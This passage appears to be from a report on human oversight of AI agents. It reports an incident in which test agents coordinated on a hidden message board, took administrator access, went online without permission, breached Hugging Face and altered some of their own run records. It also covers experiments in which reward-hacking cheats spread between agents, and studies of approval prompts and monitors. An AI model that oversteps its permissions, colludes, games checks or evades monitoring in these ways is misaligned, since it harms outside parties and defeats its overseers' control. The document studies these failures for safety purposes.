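| May 12 | During training, an agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file | No response recorded |
| Late May | Agents used the board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team observed both |
| June 26–27 | Agents gained administrator access to the server | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the test and to the board, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
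| July 4–6 | Heavy traffic from agents brought the server down | A second alert led responders to the administrator access. They rebuilt the server, which erased the board |
| July 7–8 | OpenAI resumed the tests, and agents set up a new board | OpenAI's security team did not detect the new board |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 |
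| July 16–17 | Agents were still active on OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed a breach. OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19 | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert at OpenAI started a new investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI stopped the tests | Staff connected the alert with Hugging Face's breach |

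OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21. No one at the company had known that its agents were responsible until nine days after the breach began. Overseers at OpenAI had about two days in which to prevent harm to Hugging Face, and none of them intervened. Most of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks some outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

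The test ran largely unattended, and nobody was assigned to approve individual actions. The incident shows a long detection delay, but it is not evidence that approval prompts fail, because the test had none.

A team had seen the message board in late May, and responders saw it again on June 27, two weeks before the breach. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know that the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. They repaired the server and let the tests continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The length of the detection delay depends on who has to notice. Someone noticed the first board within about two weeks, but the people who could stop the tests took about ten weeks to understand what the agents were doing and stop them.

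Checking the test results would not have helped. OpenAI's automated scorer looked only at whether an agent had submitted the right answer, and METR points out that an agent could have passed with an answer it got by cheating. The agents mistakenly believed that the scorer would also check how they had reached the answer, and much of their joint work was an attempt to get past that check, which OpenAI had never switched on.

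Reading each agent's work separately would have shown more, but it could still have missed why an agent acted as it did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated because its task didn't authorise harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Other agents saw the board and declined to take part, but of the 533 agents that METR counted as established on the board before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

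#### What the investigators could see

METR's account is the only independent one, and METR describes its limits in detail. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They read unredacted records of about 1,300 agent runs, including the agents' written reasoning, along with a copy of the main board. They had to ask OpenAI for the data and couldn't search its systems themselves or question the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away.

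OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance that the investigation would cover June 26 to July 13, which excludes the first sightings in May and the alert on July 19. They also agreed to exclude the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The right-hand column of the table therefore relies mostly on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says the report marks any place where information important to its conclusions is missing.

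The larger obstacle was the amount of material. One person reading the roughly 63,000 text messages on the board at 15 seconds each, the rate used earlier, would need more than 260 hours, and many of the 1,300 run records were far longer than a book. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that they misled the investigators. About 7% of the run records contained steps that agents had altered, which is a problem for any logging system.

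OpenAI argues that better monitoring would have changed the outcome. It had automated monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. The company says its current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the estimate is OpenAI's own, and the company improved its monitoring already knowing about the incident. A page also helps only if the person who receives it stops the run. In June, on-call staff received an alert about the same kind of activity and decided they didn't need to stop the run.

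### Cheating that spreads

Unlike a single incident, an experiment can show whether the agents' messages changed their behaviour or whether the same agents would have cheated anyway, because the researcher controls what each agent sees. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments, with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. That total counts an agent once for each round it took part in, and about four-fifths of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6-luna.

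Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Writing code aimed at passing the faulty test counted as cheating. In most of the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted each one.

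Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, compared with 94% for those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Part of this difference came from the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Adding that sentence to lone agents' instructions raised their cheating to 44%. In an experiment that changed only the number of accepted cheats in the record, going from none to one raised cheating from 44% to 96%. This effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested.

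Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agent saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labeled as rejected, and 34% of these agents also cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label acts as permission, and that the code itself shows a method that works even if the reviewer rejected it.

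Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours, and no submission carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. In smaller teams, a warning worked much less well once the system had labelled a cheat "accepted". After the warning, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

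The cheating didn't always carry over to the next problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

These results show that it is risky to judge a team by testing its members one at a time. Suppose a company tests ten agents alone, and each has a 7% chance of cheating. There is a 48% chance that the company sees no cheating. If the same agents then work in a team with one accepted cheat on record, nine or ten of them would probably cheat. The model is the same in both cases, and the only difference is what the agents can read.

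Results for one model may not carry over to another. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied an accepted cheat. But in another 2026 study that Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid's tasks were also all programming problems with a deliberately broken test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. It is still unknown how often a first cheat appears and gets accepted in ordinary work.

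Rejecting one agent's work doesn't undo its effect on the agents that have already read it. Vaid found that copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Deleting the cheat from the record might work better, but the experiments didn't test that.

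## How human attention fails during long monitoring

Checking an agent's finished work can miss a lot, so someone may have to watch the agent while it runs. Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring in radar operators, baggage screeners, pilots and drivers since the Second World War. Most of that research predates AI agents, so it applies to people overseeing agents only to the extent that the jobs are similar.

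### Detection falls within half an hour

British radar operators searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and motivated. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the experiments that Mackworth published in 1948. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank white face in equal steps, one per second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once per hundred movements, and participants had to report each skip. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Those who took a 30-minute break after the first half hour recovered completely.

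Telling people that the task mattered didn't help. Mackworth warned some participants to be on high alert while an aircraft on a second display crossed a supposed danger zone, and they did no better. Others got a telephone message after an hour urging them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. The message both interrupted and encouraged them, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, attributes the improvement to the interruption.

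Later studies found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. It tends to be steeper when harmless events come faster. People also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, because they can't rest between them. Both problems affect a developer watching an agent's steps scroll past, since the steps come quickly and at irregular intervals.

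### Failing to notice and hesitating to report

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons a person may miss a signal. They may be unable to tell it from the background, or they may suspect it is there but not act on the suspicion.

Suppose an overseer judges how suspicious each action looks on a scale where harmless actions average 0 and harmful ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The overseer's *sensitivity*, written d′, is the gap between the two averages measured in standard deviations, which is 2 here. The *criterion* is the level of suspicion at which the overseer intervenes, so an overseer with a higher criterion is more reluctant to raise an alarm.

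| | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the watch | 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Later, if only reluctance has grown | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Later, if only sensitivity has fallen | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |

The miss rate rises to 50% in both cases, but the remedies differ. If the overseer has become reluctant to flag actions, an employer can reward catches or stop complaining about false alarms, and the criterion may return to 1. If sensitivity has fallen, the same incentives only make the overseer flag more harmful and harmless actions alike, and getting the miss rate back to 16% would require flagging half of all harmless actions.

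The miss rate alone can't show which change has happened. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) adds that many common vigilance tests produce too few false alarms to calculate either measure reliably.

Klein and Feltmate trace the disagreement about Mackworth's decline to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory concluded that watchers only became more reluctant to report a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they lost sensitivity. By the late 1970s most of the evidence favoured reluctance. Sensitivity seemed to fall only when events came at least once every 2.5 seconds and the watcher had to compare each one with a remembered standard. In 1995 See and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 138 conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71, and not only in fast tasks that relied on memory.

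Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this loss of sensitivity is a statistical artefact. Many watchers raise hardly any false alarms. When they become more reluctant to report a target, their detections fall but their false alarms have almost no room to fall, so their calculated sensitivity drops. In the experiment, people watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional names of other animals, which caused more false alarms. When the researchers compared this group's responses to the two kinds of animal names, sensitivity held steady and only the reluctance to respond increased.

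The watcher's mind may also wander for a while, and they then report nothing. In one large data set, a reanalysis that allowed for such lapses no longer found good evidence of lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but that dismissing all of them is unjustified.

This leaves employers unsure how much incentives can help. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes the view that motivation and effort drive people's growing reluctance to report signals, in which case rewards should help. Rewards would do less for a real loss of sensitivity, and Mackworth's danger-zone warning suggests they may not help much with lapses either. Overseeing an agent also relies heavily on memory, since a deletion may look wrong only to someone who remembers what the user asked for.

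### Rare problems are easier to miss

Unlike Mackworth's participants, a person who answers an approval prompt or reads a trace can look at each action for as long as they like. This makes the work closer to screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays in front of the viewer until they choose to move on. But screeners, too, are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare.

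Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss more targets in a visual search when targets appear less often. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when targets were present half the time and 30% when they were present 1% of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and calls the effect stubborn.

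Signal detection theory suggests why overseers miss harmful actions when such actions are rare. In the example above, with a sensitivity of 2, an overseer who wants to make the fewest mistakes should set the criterion at 1 if half of all actions are harmful. If only 1% are harmful, the overseer should set it at 3.3, which produces almost no false alarms but misses 90% of the harmful actions. To bring the best criterion back to 1, an employer would have to treat one missed harmful action as equally bad as 99 false alarms.

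Experiments partly support this explanation. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduce the rare-target effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and the only one that improved detection also raised false alarms, as a lower criterion would. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses to drifting attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials.

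People are also more likely to miss a kind of target when that kind is rare. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports a logarithmic relationship, in which each tenfold drop in frequency lowers the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. If 1% of an agent's actions are harmful and those actions are split equally among 20 kinds, each kind makes up only 0.05% of what the overseer sees.

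These figures come from picture searches, where a target is obvious once someone looks at it. A harmful command may not be obvious even to someone who reads it. An experiment with 1,053 testers provides a more direct measure for agents.

### Trusting a machine that usually works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had forty participants fly a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

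After about 20 minutes, participants monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those monitoring a routine whose reliability kept changing. The researchers called this reduced checking *complacency*. It disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task, and they caught failures very efficiently whatever the routine's reliability.

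That last result matters for agents because people often use an agent so that they can do something else. A developer who answers email while the agent runs is in the same position as the participants who were also flying the plane. The result also complicates Mackworth's, since people who only monitored stayed effective for half an hour at a time. The results may differ because of how noticeable the failures were or how often they occurred.

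*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots, notes that operators of extremely reliable systems tend to underestimate the chance of failure. They then check the system less often, so they are less likely to notice problems that could correct their estimate. This tendency is closely related to the automation bias named in the AI Act.

Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu that found some evidence of this among experienced developers who oversee coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, but neither would have protected the survey folder in the tidying run.

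### Taking over after a period of watching

Overseers need to understand what is going on as well as notice problems. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and then had the system fail. People with poorer *situation awareness* (their grasp of what is happening and what it means) took longer to make decisions after the failure. The researchers thought the most likely cause of the poorer awareness was that people had shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it. People kept more awareness when they had more control. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved.

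Most measurements of takeover time come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles. In one collection of 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. A minority of drivers take far longer than average, so a car that allows only the average time doesn't give them enough.

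These times end when the driver first deliberately uses the wheel or brake, which may be well before the driver is back in control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* timed the reaction and the return to control separately. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, though one driver took 21.2 seconds to regain control after reacting.

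Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over better when a warning gives them more time than they need, but do worse again when it comes much too early, partly because they may treat an early warning as a false alarm.

An agent's overseer probably needs much longer to take over than a driver does, because a driver can look up and see the road, while a developer has to reconstruct the situation from what the agent has done. Reading the 13 steps up to the deletion, at 15 seconds each, would take over three minutes, and the whole tidying run lasted two and a half minutes. Unlike a driver, the developer also got no request to take over, because the agent didn't detect a problem.

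### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge attributed these difficulties to automation itself. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where computers were taking over routine control and leaving operators to watch and step in when something went wrong.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, which are often the hardest. An operator who takes over probably needs more skill than usual, because something unusual has probably happened. But skills fade without practice, and a formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching "may now be an inexperienced one." She worried that the plants of the time relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation wouldn't have that experience. A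 very reliable system may therefore need the most investment in training, because its operators rarely get to practise.

Operators also need time to work out what the plant is doing. Before automation, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't do this. For a developer returning to an agent's half-finished work, those 15 to 30 minutes may be a better comparison than the few seconds a driver needs to take over.

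A person can't check in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly if a company installed it because it makes better and faster decisions than people do. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using judgement the company already considered inadequate. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She wrote that if people must follow the details, the computer should work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. Wiener had asked for much the same in 1960.

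She also thought it impossible to watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. That claim goes further than Mackworth's results, which showed a decline of about 10%. Making operators keep a log wouldn't fix the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A better display wouldn't fix it either, because operators stop looking at a display that hardly ever shows a fault. An alarm can get their attention back, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

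Some operators resisted their new role. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and extend it. They argue that people who oversee agents gradually lose the abilities the job requires, or, as they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". The process begins with approval fatigue. The user then loses track of the work and gets less practice doing it. This makes the next problem harder to recognise, and the user relies on the agent even more.

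They also describe a possible feedback loop through training. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users reject their work. If a tired overseer approves whatever sounds fluent, and the developer counts those approvals as successes, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These would make the overseer even less careful. In the earlier example, if the miss rate rose from 16% to 50%, half of all harmful actions would enter the training data with a person's approval. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval stops being a good sign that the work was right.

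The evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the later ones:

| Step in the argument | Evidence from people who oversee agents | Evidence by analogy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overseers stop examining what they approve | Accounts of approval fatigue and two 2026 studies of software developers | Complacency and rare-target experiments |
| Overseers lose track of the work | Developers described as "cognitively distant from the code they must review" | Endsley and Kiris; takeovers in cars |
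| Overseers lose skill over time | No measurements | Doctors using AI in colonoscopies; people writing essays with chatbots |
| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee | No measurements | Users' preference for chatbots that agree with them |

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop in the last row "potential". The loop also depends on developers continuing to train on human approvals. They note a shift towards training on feedback from AI models, and take this as another reason not to rely on human feedback to correct agents. But the same shift would weaken the loop, because approvals from tired reviewers would have less influence on training.

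The paper argues against assuming that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines, because a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks its user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. It also argues that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up, and cites growing reports of fatigue and an EEG study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a chatbot.

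Documents and actions do differ, but the difference shows that adapting is harder, not that people can't do it. The other evidence is thin. Several reports are personal blog posts, and one is an anonymous Reddit post. Lower brain connectivity while a chatbot helps with an essay doesn't establish a lasting loss of ability, and Mackworth's participants recovered after half an hour's rest. The agent data mostly concern fatigue within a session, which is a separate problem from loss of skill over months.

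Mitchell and colleagues recommend some improvements to explanations, records and interfaces, but only partly agree with others that these will be enough. They argue that an explanation helps only a person who reads it critically, and that a wrong one can mislead. An interface can't relieve an overseer's fatigue or supply expertise they lack, so employers also need measures such as breaks and rotation.

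This reply is more convincing because it doesn't depend on lasting damage. A tool that adds material to read doesn't increase the overseer's limited attention, but one that reduces the number of things to watch could avoid much of the problem. Parasuraman and colleagues found no complacency when people had only the monitoring to do. To test the larger claim, researchers would need to measure the same overseers' miss rates, when rested, before and after months of working with agents. Mitchell and colleagues report no such comparison.

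## How often people catch a dangerous action they are asked to approve

The most direct test of approval prompts is an experiment Anthropic included in an August 2026 announcement. The company announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in *auto mode*, in which a monitor checks the agent's actions and the user no longer sees most approval prompts. The experiment supported this change.

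### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the command shown in one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester allowed it. The replacement changed only the text on the screen, so nothing dangerous ran.

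Only 143 testers refused (13.6%), which is a miss rate of 86.4%. Anthropic's monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The monitor's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but it accounts for only a small part of the misses. If testers had kept refusing at the early rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still let through 874. Breaks and shorter sessions could therefore have prevented only a few of the misses.

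### What a person adds to the monitor

Anthropic also reports that the monitor blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the monitor allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both the monitor and the person, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would have been stopped, compared with 89.0% for the monitor alone. If each tester answered 30 prompts (an invented figure), people would have made more than 5,000 decisions for each extra command stopped.

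The testers rarely caught the dangerous commands that the monitor missed, which is where a person could still have been valuable. They refused 6 of the 116 commands the monitor allowed (5%), compared with 15% of the 937 it blocked. If their mistakes had been independent of the monitor's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands the monitor missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, although six refusals are few, and the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

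These figures describe the average tester rather than someone who reads every command. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* concedes that the monitor is "arguably a regression" for a person who approves every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The experiment can't show how well people would do that, because the testers had no indication that the stakes were high.

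### Weaknesses of the experiment

The testers were working in a practice environment, not on their own projects, so someone who let an agent delete a database may have read the command and decided that it didn't matter. A developer with a year's work on the same machine would probably check more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

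Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so it's hard to tell how well they could distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones. Someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have caught as many dangerous ones. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of prompts in ordinary use. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8. Urging them to be strict enough to catch half of the dangerous commands would then also lead them to refuse about 22% of the harmless ones.

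The drop from 17% to 5% may reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the two figures therefore come from different people. Anthropic says the command appeared "partway through" each session but doesn't say whether its position was random. If it always appeared after 30 minutes, for example, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts by then would be the fastest clickers, and they might have refused few commands even at the start. Anthropic's announcement also doesn't report how many testers were in the late group.

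Anthropic used the results to justify a change to its own product, and the announcement does not include the commands or the individual responses. If the commands resembled those used to develop the monitor, the 89% figure would overstate the monitor's performance. This would affect the 13.6% figure less, provided the commands were as clearly dangerous as Anthropic describes.

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, agreed on his blog the next day that the monitor was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous ones. He also asked for independent confirmation of the announcement's claim about the monitor's resistance to instructions hidden in what an agent reads. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with human testers.

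### Other studies find higher catch rates

People did better in three comparable studies from 2026, though none of them copied Anthropic's design.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

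Participants' decisions depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some participants may have welcomed the phone call, so a "miss" in this study is often less serious than approving a dangerous command.

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Across 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, but 35% of those that reached outside the task, for example to read stored credentials. They missed one command, which ran a script with an innocent name, 64.7% of the time, even though the agent's log just above the prompt showed that the script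 sent data to an outside address.

High catch rates in the game often came with many false alarms. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked one harmless command, which cleared out old build files, 45% of the time.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether people catch dangerous actions more often when the approval prompt includes more information. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The prompt shows an approved recipient and an ordinary file name, but nothing to indicate that the file contains raw invoice rows.

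Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The 20 who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Another 20, who also saw the user's original instructions and a full log, approved 32.5%. A third group saw the same information as the second, arranged around the consequence of the action, and approved 24.2%, but the difference between the second and third groups could easily be chance. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 38.6 seconds with the log, or about one and a half reviews a minute with the log.

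| Study | Harmful or unrequested share of what people judged | Share caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Yan | 39% | 59.6% |
| Wauters | About 34% | About 66% |

The higher rates all come from studies in which bad actions were common and judging actions was the participants' only task. Anthropic's testers also had to produce code, and they saw one dangerous command, often among dozens of routine ones. The gap fits the earlier findings on rare targets and on people who monitor a machine while doing something else. But the participants, actions and prompts also differed, so the table can't show how much each factor contributed.

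Most people also missed an attack in an experiment that had no approval prompts. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of résumés, with help from an agent that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong, although 75.3% felt confident that they could spot the risks of AI. The participants hadn't sat through hours of routine prompts. They were trying to finish a task, and nobody had told them to look for an attack. The low figures from Li and colleagues and Anthropic are probably the better guide to everyday work with agents.

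Showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to make them more careful. In a second group in Yan's study, an AI model approved eight of the necessary actions, which left 44 people with 10 prompts each instead of 18. All seven unrequested actions were still among the 10, and this group blocked 53.9% of them, slightly less than the people who answered all 18 prompts. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so the result is weak evidence about a full working day.

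A third group set rules in advance for spending, messages, deletions and private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when asked about actions they hadn't requested, they approved two-thirds of them.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to the August announcement. The figure in Anthropic's earlier post was 93%. Anthropic sees such a high rate as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

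The approval rate alone can't establish how often people catch dangerous actions. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who refuses only that prompt approves 99.9%, and someone who approves every prompt without reading it approves 100%. Real users refuse about 30 in 1,000, so nearly all of their refusals would be of harmless but unwanted actions, whether or not they caught the dangerous one.

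Anthropic's better evidence is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so people clearly read some of what an agent shows them. A plan is easier to judge than a permission prompt because it describes the whole task, usually in ordinary language, and the user knows what they wanted. A permission prompt typically contains much less information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Users may also reject a plan just because they want a different approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous one.

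Approval rates also leave out the prompts that users have switched off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and counts problems with the user's review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions go ahead without a prompt. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31, for example because approving a routine-looking command also authorised whatever was in the script it ran. The study collected only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often switching off prompts leads to damage. It does suggest that users who stop reading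 prompts often turn them off later to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions with and without manual approval. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the model found harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Manual sessions had a higher rate of unrequested harm at every level of severity.

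Users chose their own settings, so this doesn't show that auto mode caused the reduction. Someone working on a live database, for example, may have kept manual prompts because the work was risky. Differences in skill, task or session length could also affect the result.

Comparing only flagged sessions can also mislead, because the safety systems may flag one mode more often than the other. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involve serious harm. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because they also flag attempts that the monitor blocked, the shares of flagged sessions with serious harm are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though harm is equally common in both modes. Uneven flagging could just as well make auto mode's benefit look smaller than it is, and Anthropic hasn't published the counts needed to tell.

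A fair test would leave randomly selected accounts on manual prompts when the default changes, then compare harm between the two groups across all sessions, flagged or not. The existing figures do show that people approved actions by hand in sessions where serious harm still occurred.

### Do experienced users supervise or stop checking?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions, offers a more favourable view of users. Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user, which is short enough for an attentive person to follow. Runs at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. At two to four steps a minute, a 45-minute run contains 90 to 180 steps.

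Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action (in the loop) to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary (on the loop).

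The rise in interruptions is evidence that experienced users don't simply stop watching. But part of it might come from the change in settings, because users who have switched off approval prompts can't object by refusing one and have to interrupt instead. For this to explain the whole rise, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the others, assuming that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. A gap that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise. According to the study, experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

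In a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude, none of the common reasons for interrupting was specifically about danger. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and some of those corrections may have prevented damage. In 17%, users interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other common reasons were that users had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements.

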